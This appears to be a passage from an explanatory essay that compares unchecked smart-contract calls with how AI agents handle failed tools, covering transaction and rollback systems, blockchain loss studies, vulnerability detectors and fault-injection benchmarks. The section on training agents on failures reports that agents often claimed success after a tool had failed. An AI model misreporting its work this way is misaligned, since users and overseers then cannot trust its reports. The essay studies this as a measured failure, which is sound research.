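The fourth step prevents agents from overwriting one another's work. Atomix numbers the work in sequence. Let e(T) be the latest number in transaction T, and R(T) the set of things that T reads or changes. For each thing r, frontier(r) is a marker that reaches a number only after all work on r with a lower number has finished. T can become permanent only when

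frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T).

Suppose transaction 5 cancels a hotel room and transaction 6 changes the dates of the same booking. Transaction 6 waits because the hotel's marker cannot reach 6 until transaction 5 has finished. If the cancellation changed something transaction 6 had already read, Atomix aborts transaction 6 and retries it with current information. In a test with four agents working on the same orders, unprotected agents made about five conflicting changes per run, and agents with Atomix made none in 100 runs.

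### What Atomix recovered and what it let through

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, running GPT-4.1 on 30 tasks per method. Each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as a lost reply or a timeout. They counted a task as clean only if the agent finished it without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. In a separate test, they made 500 tasks fail after the agent had asked to send an email, so the email should not have gone out.

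| Method | Clean tasks | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0% | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 7% | 400 |
| Restoring the agent's saved state and running it again | 53% | 200 |
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |

Even without faults, the agent completed only 60% of a smaller set of tasks, so Atomix recovered most of what it could. Restoring the saved state did about as well on this measure, and a larger test with fewer faults also found no clear difference. The methods did differ on emails, because restoring an agent's state does not bring back a sent message, and running the agent again may send another. Every method still sent all 500 emails that should have gone out.

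Two other methods also sent no wrong emails, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. In an artificial test that combined conflicts, faults and confirmation messages, 65% of runs with Atomix and 17% of unprotected runs were clean at the higher fault rate. Three simpler methods scored 62% or 63%, so Atomix improved on them mainly by reducing waiting, rejected changes and code. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own versions of all the competing methods, and these may not match commercial products.

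Atomix added about 7 microseconds to each step, while a typical tool takes at least 50 milliseconds. The larger drawback is that developers must write the adapters carefully. When a developer mislabelled the email tool as reversible, 300 of the 500 emails went out. When an adapter left out some of what its tool touched, 66 of 200 runs ended with conflicting changes.

Even with perfect labels, Atomix can't make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If a task ends with an email and a bank transfer, Atomix releases one and then the other. If the second keeps failing, Atomix can't undo the first and can only report which of them went through. Other people can also see a reservation before Atomix cancels it.

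Atomix does not check whether a finished task is correct, either. Mohammadi and colleagues gave it 22 invalid transactions in which no tool had failed, and it made all 22 permanent. A check of the content, added before the final step, blocked all 22.

### Checking the whole task before anything leaves

The design in *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) centres on such a check. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a system outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the problem, and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each step is reasonable, but the message could give away the key.

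Cordon keeps the agent's work provisional until the task is over. When the agent edits a file, Cordon changes a private copy that only the agent can see. When the agent sends a message or calls an outside service to change something, Cordon holds the request in an outbox. It also records which results went into each edit and message, so it can trace the Slack message back to the logs even if the summary does not quote the key. When the task ends, Cordon examines everything together.

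In Chen and colleagues' notation, let W and D be the files the task has written and deleted, E its outside actions, and C the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the system's policy at that moment. The rule for making a task T permanent is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

To pass validation, the task must satisfy the current rules, its outside actions must still be waiting in the outbox, and Cordon must still be able to undo its file changes. If validation succeeds, Cordon copies the edits to the real files and releases the actions. Otherwise, it discards both the edits and the actions.

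Chen and colleagues tried this on 45 workflows with a harmful outcome, such as a leaked secret or a mass deletion. An ordinary agent produced that outcome in all 45, and Cordon stopped all 45. Stand-ins for nine existing kinds of defence, including sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26. Each stand-in was tested on only five workflows, so these totals combine nine separate tests. Cordon's perfect score is less surprising because the workflows covered five kinds of risk that its rules address. Cordon did not lower the agent's scores on two benchmarks of ordinary tasks.

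In 15 trials with scripted failures, Cordon also restored files in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, took 21.74 milliseconds with its most thorough commands, and the task could continue in 12 trials. But Cordon does more work in advance, so failing, rolling back and resuming took 179 milliseconds in total, compared with 111 with Git.

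Cordon's own processing took up 22% to 23% of the running time in the 45 workflows, excluding time spent waiting for approval. The runs were still about a quarter shorter than the ordinary agent's because Cordon stopped many of them early, a saving that would not occur on harmless tasks. When the system asked for approval of risky actions and always received it, the average task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55, an increase of 22.7%, though a busy person might take much longer to answer.

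Cordon can't take back an outside action once it has released it. It keeps a record of what it sent so someone can arrange a refund or a correction. After a crash, it doesn't resend a message unless it has evidence that the first attempt didn't go through. Cordon also can't undo changes made through a tool that bypasses it, but it either blocks or records them. If a crash interrupts a command, a person has to work out how far the command got.

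### Forgetting a failed attempt

The text that an agent has read also persists after a failure. Restoring its files leaves the failed attempt in the conversation, where it can influence the next one. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, deal with this by adapting the four guarantees of a database, known by the initials ACID:

| Guarantee | In a database | In their agent |
|---|---|---|
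| Atomicity | A transaction takes effect completely or not at all | A step counts only after it passes a check |
| Consistency | The data always obey the rules | The result fits the task and the evidence, even if the agent's route to it varies |
| Isolation | Transactions running together do not disturb one another | Failed attempts and other agents' unfinished work stay out of the way |
| Durability | Completed transactions survive a crash | Accepted results and the evidence for them stay on record |

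The ACID-Agent system analyses data in repeated cycles. It explores the files without changing them, writes and runs code, and checks the result. If the check fails, it throws away the changes and removes the attempt from its memory, but keeps the feedback for the next try. This closely resembles a contract's revert. The agent gets two retries for each step.

The check looks for errors, asks a language model to review the work, and estimates whether the code makes use of the evidence. For this estimate, a small model calculates its confidence in a piece of code as

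exp( (1/n) × Σ log pᵢ ),

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the confidence is 0.6. The system calculates this once with the notes from the exploration and once without them. If the notes barely change the model's confidence, the code probably doesn't rely on them, and the agent tries again.

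On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% with the model Qwen3.5, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the same model. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the gain was smaller, from 74.2% to 77.4%. With Qwen3.5, ACID-Agent ran 22.8 pieces of code per task, compared with 9.4 for Claude Code. ACID-Agent also cost more per task, at $0.10 instead of $0.08 with Qwen3.5 and $0.61 instead of $0.12 with GLM-5.2.

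Much of the gain may come from the extra exploration and checking. To isolate the effect of discarding failed attempts, Sun and colleagues left them in the files and the agent's memory. The score on environmental tasks, one of the benchmark's six subject areas, then fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. This is the most direct evidence in the three studies that discarding failed attempts helps an agent's later work, though it comes from one subject area and one model.

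None of these tasks involved an email, a payment or a booking. The guarantees that *Agentic Transaction* defines include compensating for outside actions, but its experiments show only that the approach works for files and notes that the agent controls.

### When only part of a task can be undone

The advice to contract programmers is to check every call and revert if one fails. The advice to check also applies to agents, and it matters more for them because a missed failure is harder to clean up. But an agent's check has to come before the first irreversible action. A contract can check at the end of a transaction and still protect every earlier step, whereas a check at the end of an agent's task protects only the steps that the system can reverse or has not yet released.

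Reverting works for files, database entries and unsent messages, and Atomix and Cordon extend it by keeping messages unsent for longer. Some tasks can't continue until a message is sent and answered. For example, an agent may have to ask a hotel about wheelchair access before choosing a flight. The developer then has to split the task at that point and accept that anything already sent can't be undone.

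Even a complete revert doesn't help if nobody detects the error. Venus's contracts could revert any loan while it was being made, but they lent against the false LUNA price because every check passed. Atomix's 22 invalid transactions went through for the same reason. An agent that can roll back its work still needs outside evidence of whether the work is right.

An agent's owner can sometimes reverse its actions after the task is over, whereas a completed payment between contracts is final unless the recipient returns it. For example, a hotel may accept a cancellation the next morning, or a shop may refund a mistaken order a week later. A late check is therefore more useful for agents than for contracts, provided the system has recorded what it sent and to whom.

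## Testing for unchecked results and estimating the harm

A missing check does no harm until a call fails. The 2016 scan of Ethereum counted contracts that lacked the check, but that count gives little idea of how much money people lost. To estimate the losses, researchers have to find calls that failed and see what the contract did next. They can do this because Ethereum's ledger is public, so anyone can replay an old transaction and see each instruction it executes.

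### A rule for finding ignored failures

Perez and Livshits (2021), in *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities*, did this for contracts that earlier studies had flagged as faulty. They replayed more than 20 million transactions and recorded a trace of each one, listing the instructions that ran and the values they used. They then searched the traces with logical rules. Their rule for an ignored failure is

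call_result(v, 0) ∧ ¬condition_flow(v, _)

The first part matches a call that returned a value v of 0, which means the call failed. The second part uses condition_flow(v, w), which is true if w is v or was computed from v, and the program used w to choose between two paths. The symbol ¬ means "not", and the underscore stands for any value. The rule therefore matches a failed call whose result never influenced a condition.

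The rule would match the throne game, because `send` returned 0 and the contract crowned the new player without using that result. It would not match if the contract had passed the result to `require`, which uses it to decide whether to continue. The rule can miss a contract that checks the result and then does the wrong thing anyway. Perez and Livshits expected this to be rare, because programmers who use the result typically put it in a `require` or a similar statement.

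The rule also matches only failures that happened, so a search of traces will miss a contract that has no check if none of its calls ever failed. A tool that reads the contract's code will still flag it.

### How much ether was affected

The contracts came from six research projects, which together had analysed 821,219 contracts and flagged 23,327 for at least one of six faults. The flagged contracts held about 3.12 million ether, worth roughly $600 million at May 2020 prices. The table shows how many contracts the earlier tools flagged for each fault, and how many showed signs of it in their transactions.

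| Fault | Flagged contracts | Contracts with the fault in their traces | Ether affected, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored failure | 11,427 | 264 | 272 |
| Reentrancy | 4,337 | 116 | 6,076 |
| Result depends on the order of transactions | 1,881 | 54 | 297 |
| Number too large or small for its type | 2,492 | 62 | 1,842 |
| Ether locked in the contract | 7,285 | 0 | 0 |
| Strangers can take an owner's actions | 5,163 | 42 | 0 |
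| Any of these | 23,327 | 463 | 8,487 |

Perez and Livshits concluded that at most 1.98% of the flagged contracts had been exploited, affecting 0.27% of the ether at stake. They use "exploited" for any transaction that triggered a fault, whether by accident or attack.

For ignored failures, the estimate used the smaller of the ether that the contract failed to send and the contract's balance at the time. The total was 271.89 ether, or about $54,000, and five contracts accounted for 60% of it. The largest amount, 56.7 ether, came from an abandoned pyramid scheme. It had tried 21 times to pay out 2.7 ether, and every payment failed, so some participants probably never received their rewards. In another contract, the owner tried to reduce the fees, but the number dropped below zero and wrapped around to an enormous value. The contract then tried to send large sums without checking whether the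 payments had worked.

Most of the ether in the reentrancy figure was never stolen. About 5,885 of the 6,076 ether came from one contract on the Maker platform, whose developers attacked it themselves to confirm that the fault was real. Without that test, the total for all six faults falls from 8,487 ether to about 2,600, or 0.08% of the amount at stake.

The amount at stake is also misleading, because most of it was probably never in danger. Only about 2,000 of the flagged contracts held any ether, and ten of them held about 95% of the total. Perez and Livshits examined the six richest and found no exploitable fault in the five they could identify. One was the Ethereum Foundation's wallet, which Oyente had flagged for reentrancy. Only its owners can use the wallet, so an outside attacker could not have exploited the fault even if it had been real.

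### Losses outside the sample

The sample does not include The DAO, where the theft was more than 400 times the total that Perez and Livshits found and larger than the combined balance of all their flagged contracts. It also leaves out the wallets that a bug in a shared Parity library froze in 2017, one of which contained 306,276 ether. When Perez and Livshits tested these two cases separately, the rules detected both.

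The total for ignored failures also seems to omit King of the Ether Throne, since the largest amount in the study is 56.7 ether, well below the 200 ether that went missing in that game.

The study ends in mid-2020 and counts only ether, not attacks on tokens. Decentralised finance, which runs lending and trading services on contracts, grew quickly after that and relies heavily on tokens. The 2021 attack on Cream Finance alone cost about 15 times the value of all the reentrancy attacks that Perez and Livshits counted. Their study is good evidence that most flagged contracts lost nothing, but it is a poor guide to total losses because a few very large thefts account for so much of the money.

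### Tools that disagree about the same code

The lists of flagged contracts were unreliable. Perez and Livshits compared three tools that look for reentrancy, two at a time. For each pair, they considered only contracts that both tools had analysed and at least one had flagged. Oyente and Securify agreed on 185 of 774 such contracts (23.9%), Oyente and Zeus on 3 of 104, and Zeus and Securify on 2 of 108.

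One reason is that the tools define reentrancy differently. Ressi and colleagues examined the rules of the main detectors and found them incompatible. Solhint reports any change to a contract's records after an external call. Mythril reports such a change only if the call was low-level and passed on more than 2,300 units of gas. sFuzz builds an attacking contract and reports a fault only if the attack re-enters the original contract.

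Ressi and colleagues then tested 12 tools, 10 machine-learning models and 9 large language models on 432 real contracts that they had labelled by hand. They scored each detector by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where the precision P is the share of its reports that were correct and the recall R is the share of the faults that it found. The best conventional tools and machine-learning models scored up to 0.87, and the best language models 0.96. On 143 short contracts written to cover difficult cases, the top scores were 0.76 for a tool and 0.82 for a language model.

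An unchecked call ought to be easier to detect, since a tool only has to check whether the program uses the flag. *Investigating Vulnerability Detection Tools and Solidity Compiler Versions* (Bodner, 2025), a thesis at TU Wien, tested this with 595 tiny contracts, 280 of which had the fault. Bodner generated them from templates, varying the kind of low-level call, what the program did with the flag, and the compiler version. The table covers the 315 contracts that made the call in an ordinary function. The rest made it in the code that runs once when the contract is set up.

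| Tool | Share of faulty contracts found | Share of reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mythril | 83% | 80% |
| Slither | 50% | 100% |
| ConFuzzius | 43% | 80% |

Each tool had its own blind spot:

- **Mythril** found every faulty contract built with the four older compiler versions, but only 14% of those built with version 0.8.29. It missed all the new ones except those that used `send`.
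- **Slither** found every contract that threw the flag away, but none that stored the flag in a variable and never looked at it.
- **ConFuzzius**, which runs a contract on generated inputs, found every fault involving `send` or `call` and none involving the other low-level calls.

The false alarms from Mythril and ConFuzzius seem to come from functions that return the flag to their caller. Whether this is a fault is debatable, because the caller may check the flag.

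For any two of the tools, fewer than half of the faulty contracts found by either tool were found by both, so using two tools is much better than using one. From Bodner's figures, Mythril and Slither together would have found about 91% of the faulty contracts in the table, and all the ones they missed used the newest compiler version. The templates give each variation equal weight, though, so the percentages don't show how the tools would perform on the mix of code that programmers write.

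Like Foundry's linter, the Solidity compiler warns programmers when they discard the result of a low-level call, but it still compiles the contract. Bodner cites a study of about 503,000 contracts by Kado and colleagues, which found that unchecked calls became less common with version 0.8 of the compiler. The count was still high, partly because of false alarms and partly because people copy old code.

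### Where the faults rank

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks the ten most serious weaknesses in smart contracts. OWASP's *Unchecked External Calls* (2025) ranks this weakness sixth. It acknowledges that its corrected example is still unsafe. The example checks whether a `delegatecall` succeeded, but anyone can choose the address it calls and so run their own code with the contract's powers.

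A new edition of the *OWASP Smart Contract Top 10* came out in February 2026. According to Zealynx, a contract auditing firm, it draws on 122 incidents from 2025 that cost about $905 million in total, and reentrancy has fallen to eighth place. The top three, as listed by ohmygod, are poor access control, faulty business logic and price oracle manipulation. Checking whether a call succeeded would not prevent an oracle attack. The ranking helps auditors decide what to look at first, but it does not estimate how many contracts with a particular fault will lose money.

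### Making tools fail on purpose

For agents, the counterpart of these detection tools is fault injection, which is closer to ConFuzzius than to Slither because testers run the agent instead of reading its code. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) traces the idea to chaos engineering, which Netflix developed by disrupting its live services to see whether they would recover.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, one of the larger tests of this kind, with 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks. The simplest tasks follow a single chain of tools, while the hardest have several branches with alternative tools on each. Zhu and colleagues ran every task without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault, making 2,000 versions. The faults were loud or silent, and either affected one call or lasted for the whole task. If several tools could do the same job, the fault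 affected whichever one the agent tried first, so the agent couldn't avoid it by luck.

They tested nine models, with and without a prompt that warned of tool failures and described ways to recover. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed for two of the models.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | – | 71.3 | – |
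| Loud, temporary | 49.0 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| Loud, permanent | 27.0 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Silent, temporary | 5.8 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 | 34.0 |

Zhu and colleagues also measured recovery separately from task completion. They counted an agent as having recovered if it tried again, switched to another tool, or stopped when no route was left, whichever the fault called for. With the warning, the average recovery rate was 81.4% for temporary loud faults and 38.1% for permanent ones. When the faults were silent, the rate was 53.8 points lower for temporary faults and 20.5 points lower for permanent ones, an average drop of 37.15 points. The drop was smaller for permanent faults mainly because agents recovered from few of the loud ones to begin with.

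The warning helped much more here than Dip and colleagues' plain warning did in their counting test. Many of ToolMaze's silent faults leave a visible clue, such as a negative number of items in stock. The prompt also suggested next steps to the agents, which fits Panthi and Abdelfattah's finding that a warning needs to name other tools.

Larger models were only slightly better at recovering. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points on fault-free tasks but only 4.9 points in recovery. The sample is small, and the models come from several developers and differ in much more than size.

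### Why a simpler test gave better results

Agents did far better in Gupta's ReliabilityBench, which covers scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, over 1,280 runs. In the runs with faults, 15% to 20% of tool calls went wrong. A program checked whether the final records were right, for example whether the correct passenger had a confirmed seat.

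Gupta compared ReAct, a simple agent design that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent reviews its own failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Gupta suggests that ReAct's plain retries worked better, but with so few faults the difference could be due to chance.

When a further test introduced one kind of fault at a time, agents completed 98.75% of tasks with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.75% when the service told them to slow down. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the best and worst results differ by only four runs and the ranking of the faults is uncertain. Gupta's observation that agents sometimes gave up instead of waiting is still useful.

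The tasks probably explain most of the gap between the two benchmarks. Gupta's agents needed an average of two to five tool calls per task, and most of the faults went away if the agents retried. A partial response may also do no harm if the agent only has to book a meeting. Zhu and colleagues put each fault in a tool that the task depended on, and their tasks needed at least five calls. Kraishan, whose experiments used the same approach, warns that the numbers from these studies can't be compared directly because the tasks, faults and definitions of success differ.

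### Training agents on failures

Fault injection can also produce training data. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, started from recorded runs in which agents used tools. When a run contained a failure, they cut it off at that point and had GPT-5 write a recovery. This gave them more than 50,000 examples, which they used to train four small open models. The training loss was

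L = L_SFT + λ L_rec,

where L_SFT measures how well the model predicts the whole run, L_rec measures the same thing for the recovery steps alone, and λ sets how much extra weight those steps get. The trained agent also had a collection of more than 55 typical failures. When an error occurred, it looked up the most similar one and followed the recommended response.

| Model | Recovery, untrained | Recovery, trained | Recovery, trained but without the collection |
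|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 89.7% | 61.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7% | 94.7% | 73.3% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 96.1% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 79.8% | 48.6% |

Vuddanti and colleagues also counted how often an agent claimed success after a failure, which is their closest measure to an unchecked return value. The share of failures followed by such a claim fell from 71% to about 17% for Gemma and from 43% to about 5% for Qwen.

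These gains are large, but GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the recoveries and graded the results, so an agent could score well partly by learning patterns specific to GPT-5. The lookup also needs an error to match, so it gives little protection against a bad result that looks normal. The models are small and old by current standards, and the training might help less with a model that already handles errors well.

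### Testing the tools instead of the agent

A developer can look for silent failures without involving a model. Dip and colleagues describe a method called a value swap, in which the tester sends a query with a filter, changes the filter's value, and sends it again. If a database reports the same number of records for humans as for mice, it is probably ignoring the filter. In their survey of public research APIs, the method caught 26 of the 28 wrongly named filters that the services had ignored.

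They also reviewed 84 documented operations in 13 public APIs and judged that 61 allow some exact check of this kind. The other 23 need rules learned from earlier results. This testing resembles a contract audit more closely than fault injection does, because it examines ordinary code and usually gives the same answer each time.

### Why the contract rule does not carry over

Perez and Livshits's rule depends on whether a result influenced a condition. In a contract, a tester can check this by tracing the value through a list of instructions. In a language model, everything in the conversation can affect the calculation of the next word, so an error message nearly always has some influence, but that influence may not change what the agent does.

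A tester can instead compare two versions of the same moment. Let h be the conversation so far, f a failed result and s a successful one. The tester runs the agent many times from the same point and compares

P(a | h + f) with P(a | h + s)

for each possible next action a. If the probabilities are the same, the failure made no difference to what the agent did. If they differ, the agent reacted, but the tester still has to judge whether it reacted sensibly. No such judgement is necessary to apply the contract rule, although a contract can also respond to a failure badly.

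The comparison takes many runs because the same agent can behave differently each time. Bodner ran all three contract tools twice and got identical results, while Kraishan's agents reached the same end state in only 63.3% of repeated fault-free runs. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 200 runs of each agent to distinguish one that handles a failure correctly 90% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. Changing the model or the prompt can alter these probabilities, so the tester has to start again after either change.

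There is also no public ledger of what agents do. Perez and Livshits could find every failed call in the histories of the contracts they studied, including failures that nobody had noticed or reported. The companies that run agents usually own the records of their tool calls. Dip and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on the internal platform of Genentech, a biotechnology company, and company policy prevented them from releasing the logs even though the database records were invented. Press reports of agent failures would be a poor substitute because they would miss errors that nobody noticed and would not show how many tool calls had gone well.

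### What the loss figures can tell us about agents

The fifth expectation from the contract record was that few unchecked calls lead to loss. This held for the contracts that Perez and Livshits studied. Only 264 of the 11,427 contracts flagged for ignoring failures had actually ignored one, and the money involved was small. Total losses across all contracts have not been low, however, because a single case like The DAO can lose a large sum even when thousands of other faults do no harm.

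No comparable loss rate for agents is known. To estimate one, a researcher would need at least four numbers:

expected loss = (tool results) × (share that are wrong) × (share of wrong results that agents use) × (average cost of using one)

Fault injection measures the third number, but only for faults the tester chose. The studies described here don't measure how often tools return wrong results in ordinary use, or the average harm from using one. Suppose an agent receives a million tool results and uses half of the wrong ones. If one result in 10,000 is wrong, it uses 50 wrong results. If one in 100 is wrong, it uses 5,000. In either case, the total loss could be close to zero if the agent is suggesting restaurants, or very large if it is paying invoices.

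The percentages for contracts cannot be used to estimate the missing figures for agents. They were low partly because most of the flagged contracts were empty and the ones holding the most money could be operated only by their owners. People usually give an agent tools to do something useful, so a smaller share of agents may have nothing at stake. However, a person often reads an agent's answer before acting on it and may catch the mistake. Losses from agents may well be concentrated in a few cases, as they are for contracts, but there is not yet enough public data to tell.
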